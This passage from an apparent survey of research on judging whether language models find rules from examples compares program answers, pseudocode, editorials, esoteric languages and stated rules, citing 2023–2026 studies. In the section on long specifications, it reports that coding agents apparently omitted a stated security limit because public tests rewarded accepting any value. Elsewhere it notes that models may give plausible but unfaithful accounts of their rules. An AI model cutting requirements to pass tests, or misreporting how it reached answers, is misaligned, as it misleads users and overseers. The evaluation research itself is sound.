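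They also gave the models pseudocode derived from a solution in one language and asked for a program in another. From pseudocode based on Python solutions, the models wrote correct programs 75% of the time in Python, 62% in C++ and 44% in Rust. The models and the pseudocode were the same in each case, so the drop is unlikely to reflect a difference in how well the models understood the solution. Changing the language of the original solution made almost no difference, with the success rate for Rust programs staying between 44% and 47%. This is some of the clearest evidence that when models must answer with a program, their scores can fall for reasons unrelated to the rule. An evaluator who asked these models to write rules in Rust would conclude that they understood far fewer rules than one who asked for Python.

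Results varied widely between models. Given pseudocode for the hard problems, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote correct Python 79% of the time, up from 20% without it. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, went from 0% to 23%. The 4-billion-parameter Phi-3.5 wrote no correct Rust programs for the hard problems even with the pseudocode.

How much detail a model needs also depends on its ability. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's description of a well-known algorithm for finding prime numbers left out the familiar steps. The stronger models filled them in successfully, but the weaker ones failed more often and never succeeded in Rust.

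PseudoEval's filtering may have raised the rates. To remove faulty pseudocode, Wu and colleagues discarded 22 items that no model could code in ten attempts. They attribute these failures to mistakes by DeepSeek-R1, but a correct item that was very hard to code would also have been discarded. The 22 items made up only about 2% of the collection, so any effect on the averages is small. More importantly, pseudocode also supplies the algorithm, so the rates would probably be lower for rules stated without a method.

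Hadhoud and colleagues tested larger models on harder problems and asked for programs in C++. They supplied contest editorials, which leave more of the implementation to the model than pseudocode does. Across their 19 models, the average share of problems solved rose from 23.2% without an editorial to 37.7% with one written by an expert. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, improved from 67.5% to 83.1%.

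With the expert's editorial, GPT-5 still failed mostly on the problems that human teams had solved least often. It solved 96.2% of the easiest third of the problems and 92.9% of the middle third, but only 62.1% of the hardest third (18 of 29). Without an editorial, it had solved 11 of those 29.

Hadhoud and colleagues treat the remaining failures as failures of implementation. That is mostly reasonable, but editorials are written for skilled contestants and may omit steps they would find obvious. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with an editorial it had written itself (45.8%) than with the expert's (43.4%), a difference of two problems. This difference could be due to chance, but it shows that an expert's wording is not always the best for a model, as GPT-4's "3x3" square did on a smaller scale.

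Contest programs must also finish within a time limit. Many of the Claude models' failed programs were too slow, but a slow program may still follow a correct rule. Evaluators who set strict time limits on program answers are therefore also testing whether the model can write fast programs.

### When the examples leave the rule open

In the studies above, models often failed to code a rule they had been told. In a 2026 experiment, by contrast, models coded the stated rule perfectly but wrote poor programs from examples. The researchers attribute the poor programs to the examples, though this result would normally suggest that the models were bad at finding rules.

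In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) studied programs that predict how a small simulated world changes after each action. One world represents a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. Most of its rules are simple, but one increases the number of bugs by a quarter of the debt, rounded down. The researchers scored each program by the share of test situations in which it predicted the next state exactly. The test situations covered the special cases in the rules, and a further set used numbers ten times as large.

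| Information supplied | Model | Exact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in words | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 1.00 |
| Observed changes only | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 |
| Observed changes only | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | 0.33 |
| Observed changes only | gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 0.43 |

Weak coding does not explain the gap for the 7-billion-parameter model, since it coded the stated rules perfectly. Its size does not explain the gap either, because the larger models did no better. Schwoebel and colleagues argue that the observed changes did not contain enough information for even an ideal reasoner to recover the rule. They had recorded the changes under randomly chosen actions, which rarely let much debt build up, so the effect of debt on bugs was hard to see.

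In a simulation supporting the argument, a computer started from 108 possible sets of rules and crossed out those that the observations contradicted. With random actions, it never identified two of the five hidden rule sets within the budget. With actions chosen to tell the remaining candidates apart, it identified the exact rules after an average of 11.2 observations.

The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The 30-billion-parameter model's program reproduced only about 90% of the changes the model had been shown, so the model had also failed to fit the evidence it had. Still, the experiment shows that a program may be wrong for a third reason, besides a missed rule or a coding error. The examples may fit several rules, and the model may have picked a different one from the evaluator. A translation check cannot detect this, because stating the rule removes both the ambiguity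 and the need to infer the rule. This problem did not arise in the string-to-grid task, since the models saw all sixteen inputs.

The perfect score comes from one model in one small world, although programs that the same model wrote for two other worlds also ran without error in every 20-step test. A weaker model with 3 billion parameters wrote programs that all passed the automatic checks for running properly and keeping the world in a permitted state, but none of them got every branch of the rules right.

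### Long specifications

Real software usually has to satisfy many rules at once. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, write four kinds of network software from written specifications. The programs were typically a little over 200 lines long. Each model worked as a coding agent that could create files, run its program on a small set of public tests and fix it if a test failed. The researchers then used hidden tests to check whether the program met the security requirements.

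With the full specification, the median model failed none of the security tests for three of the four components and 15% of them for the fourth. Many of the failures on the fourth came from one requirement that the specification had left out. All 42 programs for this component lacked it, yet 13 of the 14 models that wrote them named it when the researchers asked what such a program would need. When the researchers added the requirement to the specification, the failure rate on the corresponding test fell from 100% to 34%. The omission therefore explains most of the original failures on that test, but not all of them.

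The models also broke rules that the specification had stated from the beginning. One rule required the program to compare several pieces of information before accepting a message. Programs written by four Claude models implemented it incorrectly in 2 of 12 runs. Li and colleagues suspected that the wording was at fault and added a worked example, but the new programs also failed in 2 of 12 runs. They interpret this as a real limit on the models' ability to implement the rule. With so few runs, though, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

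Another stated rule put an upper limit on a number that the program receives. When the models acted as the software in a conversation, without writing code, 14 of the 15 applied the limit, but seven models left it out of their programs. An upper limit takes about one line of code, so the rule can hardly have been too difficult to program. The public tests did not check the limit, and Li and colleagues suggest that working towards those tests rewarded programs that accepted any value.

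The models left the rule out of their programs even though they had been given the rule and had the skill to code it. This differs from the usual coding confound, in which a model can work out what the program should do but lacks the skill to write it. In both cases, the score on program answers understates the model's understanding of the rule.

A model may also fail to produce a program. Qwen-Max-3.8 finished only 11 of its 36 programs, mostly because it ran out of time, although its results in conversation were typical of the group. Counting each missing program as a failure to understand the rule would have ranked it far below models that handled the same rules no better.

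### Which rules current models can code

Coding ability is probably a small confound when capable models are tested on short, explicit rules about lists, strings or small tables. GPT-4 could already code most such rules in 2023, and a 7-billion-parameter model has since coded a small set of interacting rules without error. If a leading model writes a wrong program for such a rule, it is more likely to have failed to grasp the rule than to have been unable to code it. This assumption would be unsafe for models of 3 or 4 billion parameters, or for a test that requires a less common programming language.

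Coding remains a serious concern when the rule is easy to state but needs a difficult algorithm. GPT-5 still failed on 11 of the 29 hardest contest problems with an expert's explanation, and newer models may do better, but a test that includes such rules needs its own translation check. Long specifications are a problem even when every rule in them is simple. Suppose a model codes each of 20 requirements correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole program is correct is

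$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67.$$

An evaluator who accepts only perfect programs would then fail the model a third of the time, even though the model almost always codes each individual rule correctly. Scoring each requirement separately, as Li and colleagues did with their hidden tests, would avoid this.

ARC falls between these cases. Some of its rules take a line or two of Python, while others require a program to recognise shapes that a person sees at a glance. GPT-4's 45% result is too old to apply to current models, which program much better, and it would be hard to interpret even if it were recent because the descriptions were vague. A new check on ARC would need descriptions that specify details people take for granted, such as where a pattern ends.

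## Telling a coding error from a wrong rule

A translation check shows how often a model can code the rules in a test, but an evaluator has to examine a failed program to learn why the model got it wrong. The table sorts failures into five kinds.

| Failure | How to detect it | What it suggests about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not run | Error message, timeout or missing function | Almost nothing |
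| The program runs but departs from the rule that the model stated | Compare its outputs with those the stated rule would give | If the stated rule is right, the model found it and miscoded it |
| The program faithfully implements a wrong rule | The program and the stated rule agree, and both give wrong outputs | The model did not find the rule |
| The program enumerates the examples | Read the code or run it on new inputs | The model may or may not have noticed the rule |
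| The program fits the examples but not the intended rule | Run it on new inputs that separate the two rules | The model found a rule, but perhaps the examples did not determine which |

A coding slip and a wrong rule can produce identical code, as the example of `>` and `>=` showed, so an evaluator needs further evidence to tell them apart.

### Programs that do not run

A program that crashes produces no outputs to compare with the rule. A person may be able to work out the intended rule from the broken code, but under automatic scoring a missing bracket gets the same zero as a complete misunderstanding of the rule.

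Sometimes the error is in the evaluator's software, which fails to find the program in the model's reply. In *When Is Program Structure Required?*, Du (2026) gave small models puzzles in which a hidden sequence of text replacements changes one string into another, and asked for the replacements as a Python list. The original software found 4 correct answers out of 240 from Olmo-3-7B-Think, while software that accepted several notations found 67 in the same replies. Qwen3-8B got 79 with either. The original software therefore made a small difference between the models look about twentyfold.

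Length limits can have a similar effect. Du let each model write up to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text). Qwen finished only 33 of its 79 correct answers within half that limit.

A simple control is to return the error message alone and let the model try again. If the repaired program is right, the model had probably found the rule already, since a message about a missing bracket contains no information about the rule.

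### Comparing the program with the stated rule

An evaluator can ask the model to state the rule in words as well as write the program, then work out what the stated rule would give for each input. If the model writes "strictly greater than the first number" but its program uses `>=`, it has made a coding error. If the stated rule and the program both keep the first number, the model probably had the wrong rule.

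This comparison can mislead if the model writes the program first. The model may then describe its own code, so an error in the program reappears in the stated rule and looks like a wrong rule. Asking for the rule in words first avoids this, but the model may then rely on a vague sentence that it would not otherwise have used.

Sampling several programs provides evidence that does not depend on the model's description of its rule. An evaluator can request ten programs for the same task and run them all on new inputs. If they give the same wrong outputs, they probably share a wrong rule, because unrelated slips would rarely coincide. If their outputs differ, the model may have made coding errors or used different rules in different programs. To tell these apart, the evaluator can have the model state one rule and then write all ten programs from it. Any remaining differences should come mainly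 from coding errors or gaps in the stated rule.

Another control makes the coding easier by supplying helper functions. For ARC, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used an existing open-source language with 160 functions for operations such as finding objects, rotating grids and picking out the least common colour (*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*). Gemini 3.1 Pro, given five solved puzzles as examples and five attempts at each new one, wrote correct programs in this language for 361 of 392 ARC puzzles. It had to find each rule as well as code it, so neither step can have been a serious obstacle on most of these puzzles. LeGris and colleagues needed the programs for another purpose and did not try the same puzzles without the functions, so their results don't show how much the functions helped.

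Helper functions can also give the rule away through their names. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of names in a test that uses ordinary Python functions rather than the grids its title suggests. Models were given examples of a hidden function's behaviour and had to write the function. o3-mini succeeded 59.5% of the time when it was also given the function's real name, such as `is_palindrome`, and 52.7% when every function had the same uninformative name. For the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 11.0% and 4.8%. Supplying the same large set of helpers for every puzzle would reduce this problem, since a list of 160 names reveals little about any one rule.

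### Changing the language and keeping the rule

In PseudoEval, scores fell when only the programming language changed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues had earlier tested a much smaller change in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. In ThonPy, the program for "keep the numbers greater than the first one" would need `xs[1]` where Python has `xs[0]`.

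A model that fails in ThonPy may have overlooked the instruction about counting, so the researchers added a comprehension check that asked the model to run very simple ThonPy code, such as looking up one item in a list. A model that passes the check but writes faulty ThonPy programs has understood the convention but failed to apply it while programming. ThonPy was one of 11 tasks with altered conventions. GPT-4 and other models from 2023 generally did better than chance on these tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions.

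More recent tests use programming languages that are strange by design. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) set simple tasks such as printing and sorting in two of them, Brainfuck and Befunge, and put the full syntax and worked examples in the prompt. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used 80 problems, five languages and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each problem describes in words what the program should do, and the models also received the language's documentation.

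| Language | How programs work | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python, JavaScript | Ordinary code | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | Instructions lie on a grid, and execution can move in any direction | 11.2% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands change a row of memory cells | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | The program is the dialogue of a play | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | Everything consists of a few basic logical functions | 1.2% |
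| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 0% |

The strongest models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the best of them solved only 9 in Befunge. Misunderstanding the tasks doesn't explain this gap, because the models wrote correct Python programs for the same problems. Some of the problems, such as computing a factorial, are so common that the models may have reproduced memorized Python solutions, but a memorized solution still specifies what the program has to do.

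Help with planning did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of the Befunge problems when it first wrote an algorithm in pseudocode and then translated it, against 11.2% when it simply revised its own code after seeing the interpreter's output. Three example programs raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier study of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help more when a model can relate the new language to one it knows.

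In the rarest languages, the models mostly failed on syntax. In Brainfuck and Befunge, they mainly struggled to express the intended computation, so their programs could run and still give wrong outputs. Such a failure looks as if the model had the wrong rule, but these models were given the task in words and could code it in Python.

Both studies present their tests as measures of reasoning, on the view that a model with general reasoning ability should be able to use a new language from its documentation. That view is defensible, but it makes new languages a poor choice for testing rule induction. Testing in two familiar languages would be more useful. If a model codes a rule correctly in JavaScript but not in Python, it has almost certainly found the rule and made a coding error in Python.

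### Programs that fit the examples

New inputs easily expose a program that only lists the example inputs and their outputs, but a fixed set of test cases may miss a wrong rule that gives the right output for most inputs.

Wei and colleagues dealt with this by differential testing, in which software searches for an input on which the model's program and the hidden function disagree. They gave o3-mini ten examples of each of 1,114 functions, in two versions, and checked the first program it wrote for each. Of these programs, 67.6% reproduced the ten examples, but only 38.9% also passed the differential test. More than two in five of the programs that fitted the examples were therefore wrong by this standard.

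Wei and colleagues conclude that ten examples often do not determine the function. Some failures could also come from coding errors that only show up on unusual inputs, or from quirks of the hidden function. In one case, the hidden function checked whether all the items in a list were different, and the model wrote a program that compared the items in pairs. The search then found a list with items of a type the hidden function could not handle, so the hidden function crashed while the model's program did not. The model had to reproduce the crash to succeed, though most people would say its first program already showed that it understood the rule.

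Du's replacement puzzles show more exactly how examples can fit more than one rule. In one puzzle, the intended program replaces "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y", which turns "dzexa" into "dzazy". Replacing "exa" with "azy" gives the same result. Adding the example "wbawex", which should become "wbayzw", rules out that single replacement.

Du built 120 pairs of puzzles on this pattern. The two puzzles in each pair shared five examples and an intended program with two replacements, and differed only in the sixth example. In the first version, a single replacement could explain all six examples. In the second, a computer tried every permitted single replacement and found none that could. Qwen solved 67 puzzles in the first version and 12 in the second, while Olmo solved 52 and 15.

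Of Qwen's 67 correct programs for the first version, 60 failed on both of the extra inputs Du had chosen to rule out single replacements. These 60 were valid answers to the examples, but not evidence that Qwen could find a two-step rule. An evaluator who knew only that the puzzles came from two-step programs would have greatly overestimated Qwen's ability. Du also checked an existing collection of 1,008 puzzles and found 23 that allowed a single replacement where the intended program had two or three.

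An example can rule out a wrong rule even if its string doesn't change. In another puzzle, replacing "b" with "dc" fits every example except one, in which "iyxbdc" stays the same. Evaluators who discard such examples as uninformative may lose the evidence needed to identify the rule.

### Limits of the data and limits of the model

Schwoebel and colleagues blamed their models' poor programs on uninformative examples, but the models had also failed to fit some of the evidence. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) separates these two causes more carefully.

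The experiment used a small chess-like game with one unusual rule. If a game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, the player with more pieces wins. Two sizes of GPT-5.4 had to write a program that simulates the game. They received written rules that left this one out and records of games played at random. The missing rule decides only about 2.5% of such games.

Let $r$ be the chance that the rule shows up in a random game. The chance that it appears in none of $N$ games is

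$$(1-r)^N.$$

If a rule affects a fraction $r=0.0253$ of games, the chance that it affects none of the games in a sample of 40 is about 36%. In such a sample, a program with the rule and a program without it make the same predictions. Aguilar Martín proves that no score computed from those predictions can then favour the right program. A learner could still guess the rule from general knowledge of games, but the sample would not support the guess. This limit comes from the data, so it applies to any learner, human or machine.

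With 200 games, the chance of missing the rule falls to 0.6%, so the amount of data is practically no longer a limit. All 40 programs that the two models wrote in this condition still lacked the rule. When the written description included the rule, the model coded it correctly without corrections, so weak coding was not the reason for the omission.

This result was at first less convincing than it looks, because the models had hardly seen the rule that the games contained. Aguilar Martín found that the feedback cut off each error report before the expected values, and that the prompt showed only the opening moves of the sample. In a repeat that showed the models the expected results, all 12 programs still omitted the rule. In nine of them, the models corrected everything else and reached about 99.9% accuracy.

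This points to a limit of the models, though perhaps not purely in rule induction. The written description they were given omitted the rule, and they may have relied on it over a few odd results. A person given an official rulebook might do the same. Telling the models that the description could be incomplete would test this explanation.

### How feedback and repeated sampling raise scores

Execution feedback and repeated sampling are attractive controls because they let a model recover from coding slips, but they also raise scores for reasons unrelated to coding. A model that writes a correct program on only 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of writing at least one in 64 independent attempts, since $1-0.95^{64}\approx 0.96$. If every wrong program fails at least one example, a computer can discard the failures and submit a correct program, so the model scores 96% on rules it gets right only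 5% of the time. Sampling more programs does not solve the problem of undetermined rules, because a program can fit every example while following a different rule.

Du's experiment included a solver that relied on this kind of selection alone. It tried single replacements, then pairs, and returned the first program that fitted the examples. The solver had no insight into the rules, but within ten seconds of computing time per puzzle it solved all 120 puzzles of the first version and 95 of the second, far more than either language model.

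The comparison is a little unfair to language models that answer in Python, because Python allows so many possible programs that blind search would almost never succeed. A model that finds the right program once in 64 attempts has at least included the rule among its plausible guesses. Knowing which guess is right is a stronger ability, and reporting the single-attempt score beside the filtered score would show the difference.

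Feedback that contains new examples also makes it harder to tell a coding error from a wrong rule. In the test by Wei and colleagues, a model whose program failed received an input, the program's output and the correct output. It could also request the hidden function's output on inputs of its choice. o3-mini's success rate rose from 38.9% for its first programs to 56.1% for its final ones. Some of the gain may come from repaired code, but the model had also received more information about the rule by the end. Its final success rate was 51.3% when it could see ten input-output pairs and 56.1% when it could see thirty.

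An evaluator studying coding errors should limit feedback to error messages and the examples the model already has. Even then, the score could improve because the model tried again to find the rule. If the model has stated a rule and must keep to it while revising the program, the improvement is easier to attribute to corrected coding errors.

A wrong program can also pass by luck if testing is repeated. In one of Aguilar Martín's conditions, the software checked each program against a new batch of 120 games and stopped as soon as the program made no errors. A batch had a 4.6% chance of containing no evidence of the missing rule. Over as many as seven batches, the chance of at least one such batch is about 28%. For the smaller model, 6 of 20 programs got a perfect score without the rule.

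### Recovering wrong rules from wrong answers

Wrong answers can be evidence of a wrong rule even when the model wrote no program. LeGris and colleagues collected incorrect ARC grids from people and from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and looked for programs that would produce the same grids. Since the people and models had made the grids directly, bad programming could not explain their mistakes.

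The researchers first removed wrong grids that were nearly correct, blank or copied from the puzzle. For each remaining grid, they gave another language model the correct program for the puzzle and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong grid. The model made 15 attempts, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines. The researchers then ran every altered program on the test input and kept those that reproduced the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten or more cells.

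The method reproduced 49.1% of the human errors. For the models, the share ranged from 51.5% for Qwen to 62.8% for GPT-OSS at its lowest reasoning setting. Many wrong answers therefore matched the output of a specific rule close to the right one.

In one puzzle, the solver must colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches the output of a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that works for the first two examples but fails on the third. LeGris and colleagues call such a mistake attribute misselection, because the solver performs the right operation but chooses its target by the wrong feature. Attribute misselection was the most common type of error for people and for both models.

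Another check is to run the recovered programs on the puzzle's examples. On puzzles that people and models all sometimes got wrong, 40.0% of Qwen's recovered rules fitted some of the examples but not all, which suggests that Qwen had found a pattern but not tested it fully. Another 6.7% fitted every example and differed from the official rule only on the test grid. These rules fit the examples as well as the official rule does, so it is hard to call them failures of understanding.

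A recovered program is only a candidate for the rule that the solver followed, because several different programs often produce the same grid. LeGris and colleagues tested the method on 148 errors they had created, and with up to three changed lines it found a matching program for all but one. However, it recovered the exact program behind the error in only about two-thirds of cases. The language model is also given the wrong grid when it proposes changes, so it can fit a program to an answer that came about in some other way. About half of the solvers' own errors remain unexplained. Some may come from more elaborate wrong rules, which the method tends to miss because it replaces lines of the correct program without adding any.

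To tell a coding error from a wrong rule, an evaluator could ask a model for the output grid in one session and for a program in another, then run the program on the same test input. If both answers are wrong in the same distinctive way, a coding error is unlikely to be the cause, because the model also made the mistake when it wrote no code. If the grid is right and the program is wrong, the evaluator has reason to check the code for errors.

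## Asking for the rule in words instead of code

A model that states its rule in English still has to find the rule and put it into words, but it can't fail because of a misplaced index or a missing bracket.

In return, the evaluator gives up automatic scoring. A person or another model has to judge each sentence, and judges make mistakes. Suppose that a share $q$ of a model's stated rules are right, and that the judge accepts a fraction $s$ of the right rules and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The reported score is then

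$$sq+f(1-q).$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a model that gets 20% of the rules right scores 26%, and one that gets 90% right scores 82%. Such grading errors make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse, whereas coding errors nearly always lower the score.

The evaluator also can't be sure that the model used the rule it stated. The model may have reached its outputs in some other way and then written a plausible sentence about them.

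### The ConceptARC study

Beger and colleagues asked models to state rules in words to check whether those that do well on ARC puzzles are as competent as their scores suggest. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 tasks in the same format, with 30 tasks for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since superseded all three.

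The models received the grids either as tables of integers or as images, with or without the option of running Python. In every condition, a model had to give a rule in words and an output grid in the same answer. Any Python it wrote was an aid and was not scored. The human results came from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as images, drew the output grids and described their rules. The table shows the percentage of correct grids on the first attempt, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

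| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Humans | – | – | 73.0 | – |

Beger and colleagues then graded the rules by hand. They called a rule correct-intended if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, correct-unintended if it fitted the examples but relied on a different idea, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples.

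In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which was correct-intended. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the numbers that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. This happened to fit the examples, so it was correct-unintended. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit every example.

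A wrong rule can also produce the right grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the least frequent colours and took the one with the second-smallest number. Its answer was correct, and an evaluator who saw only the grid would have assumed that Claude had noticed the colour's position.

The next table covers only the tasks with correct grids and shows the percentage of rules in each class. The models could use Python.

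| Solver and input | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| o3, images | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Humans, images | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers to text puzzles came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for humans. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the rules were missing or unclear. Excluding those raises it to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's, though that is unlikely. Using text instead of images does not explain the gap, since o3's figure with images was 30%.

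Some of the unintended rules were quite reliable. In one puzzle, the goal was to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, a rule that would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. Other rules succeeded by luck. In a puzzle where the only plausible answers were a line along the top and a line down the right-hand side, a solver with the wrong rule would still be right about half the time.

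Several unintended rules relied on the numbers that represented colours. To see whether GPT-5.2, a newer model, depended on these numbers, Beger and colleagues tested it on the original ARC puzzles with the numbers replaced by symbols such as "!" and "&". Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual numbers. It may also be worse at keeping track of a table of punctuation marks than a table of numbers.

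### Rules behind the wrong grids

Beger and colleagues also graded the models' rules for tasks where the model's grid was wrong. Combining these with the rules for correct grids gives the percentage of all 480 tasks on which a model stated a good rule. The models could again use Python. The last column counts both intended and unintended rules.

| Model and input | Correct grid | Intended rule | Any rule that fits the examples |
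|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 85.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 67.9 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 29.2 |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, and the difference was statistically significant for each. Many of the wrong grids came from misreading the image, such as getting the grid size wrong. Gemini produced the right grid for about 6% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for nearly a quarter, so an evaluator who looked only at the grids would have underestimated how many it understood.

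Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overestimates the models' competence with text and underestimates it with images. The conclusion about text depends on counting only the intended rules. The unintended rules also fit the examples, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find a fitting rule should count both. By that standard, grid accuracy underestimated all three models even with text. For example, o3 stated a fitting rule for 86% of the tasks and produced the right grid for 76%.

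Judging models by their stated rules also changes how they compare. With text input, o3 produced far more correct grids than Claude, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often. Part of Claude's shortfall came from formatting, because accepting correct grids in the wrong format raises its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%.

Access to Python raised the accuracy of o3's grids with images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software. The share of tasks on which it stated the intended rule rose much less, from about 30% to 40%. Its stated rules were less affected than its grids by a difficulty that had little to do with the rule. Stated rules should have the same advantage when the difficulty is coding, but the study did not test this because it never asked for a program as the answer.

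### Did the model use the rule it stated?

Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid that came with it and judged that the two matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of input. They evidently did not require every cell to agree. With images, Gemini gave the intended rule but a wrong grid on about 19% of the tasks, yet they judged 94% of its answers consistent, apparently because they attributed many of the wrong cells to misreading the image.

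Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, made a stricter comparison. They gave GPT-4 sets of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, with labels showing which ones counted as "wudsy", an invented word whose meaning was the hidden rule. After each set, GPT-4 stated its rule and then labelled the next set. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to translate the stated rules into Python, corrected the code by hand, and ran it on the same objects.

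For 34 rules that needed only words like "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule on 96.3% of the objects. The other 78 rules mostly involved comparing objects with one another, as in "the only blue object". In a sample of 16 of these, agreement was 95.5%.

The second figure is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 did badly on those rules. It labelled only about 69% of the later objects correctly, and its stated rules accounted for about 77% of the labels it had already seen. If the errors in its labels had nothing to do with the errors in its rules, the two would have agreed on roughly

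$$0.69\times0.77+0.31\times0.23\approx 60\%$$

of the objects. The much higher agreement shows that when GPT-4 mislabelled an object, it usually did so in the way its stated rule predicted.

This does not show how GPT-4 labels objects when nobody asks for a rule. It wrote the rule first, so it may have based its labels on that rule. Asking for a rule may also have made it worse at the task. When it had to state a rule, it labelled 93.4% of the later objects correctly for the simpler rules, down from 98.7% without that request, and 68.7% for the harder rules, down from 73.7%. Loo and colleagues ran each list of objects only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

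GPT-4 could also label most objects correctly without stating the exact rule. The final rule it stated fitted all the labels for only 44.1% of the simpler rules and for none of the harder ones. When the rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4 wrote "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels. An evaluator who accepts only exact rules would give no credit for these approximations.

In the original version of this experiment, human participants' descriptions were also generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be using. A poor description is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model has not found the rule.

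Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked for the rule separately from the task. In their text adventure game, HERO'S JOURNEY, the player reads accounts of earlier quests and must work out which weapon will defeat a new guardian, or which extra steps to take first. A guardian's class might determine the weapon's size, and its role might determine the weapon's colour.

Players can try again after a wrong choice, so they could win by trying everything. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiplied each player's success rate by a measure of efficiency,

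$$\frac{n/t-1}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts needed to try every option and $t$ is the number the player used. With five options, winning at the first attempt earns 1, winning at the third earns about 0.17, and winning at the fifth earns nothing.

Across six models and eight tasks, the scores for stated rules and for efficient play had a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the seven human participants. The models' correlation was 0.72 on the weapon tasks and 0.36 on the tasks about extra steps, where it was not statistically significant. Each data point for the models is an average for one model on one task, so the correlation could arise because stronger models do better at both. It does not show that a model followed its stated rule in any particular game.

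Some results did not fit the overall pattern. On one of the weapon tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0 for its stated rules but 0.60 for play. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher for its rules (0.42) than for play (0.03) on a task about extra steps. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models can play well without knowing the rule by copying a weapon or procedure from the earlier quests, since there are few to choose from. A model might also follow a rule that it cannot describe well.

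### How reliable the graders are

In the ConceptARC study, one researcher classified each rule and another reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreements. To measure reliability, four people independently graded 192 rules. On average, two graders agreed on 84.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70. It is defined as

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49% of the rules.

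This is good agreement for a difficult judgement, but individual graders disagreed on about 15% of the rules. Discussion within the team presumably removed some errors, but small differences between models still warrant caution.

The models' rules also varied from one run to the next. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tests three times, a model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the tests. Any two runs agreed on 66% to 71% of the tests. Graders agreed with each other more often than that, so inconsistent grading is unlikely to be the only cause. A rule stated in a single run is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can find that rule.

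Grading explanations by hand takes too long for large tests, and Beger and colleagues knew of no automatic method that could reliably make their distinctions. For HERO'S JOURNEY, Zheng and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, the correct rule and had it score each explanation 0, 1 or 2.

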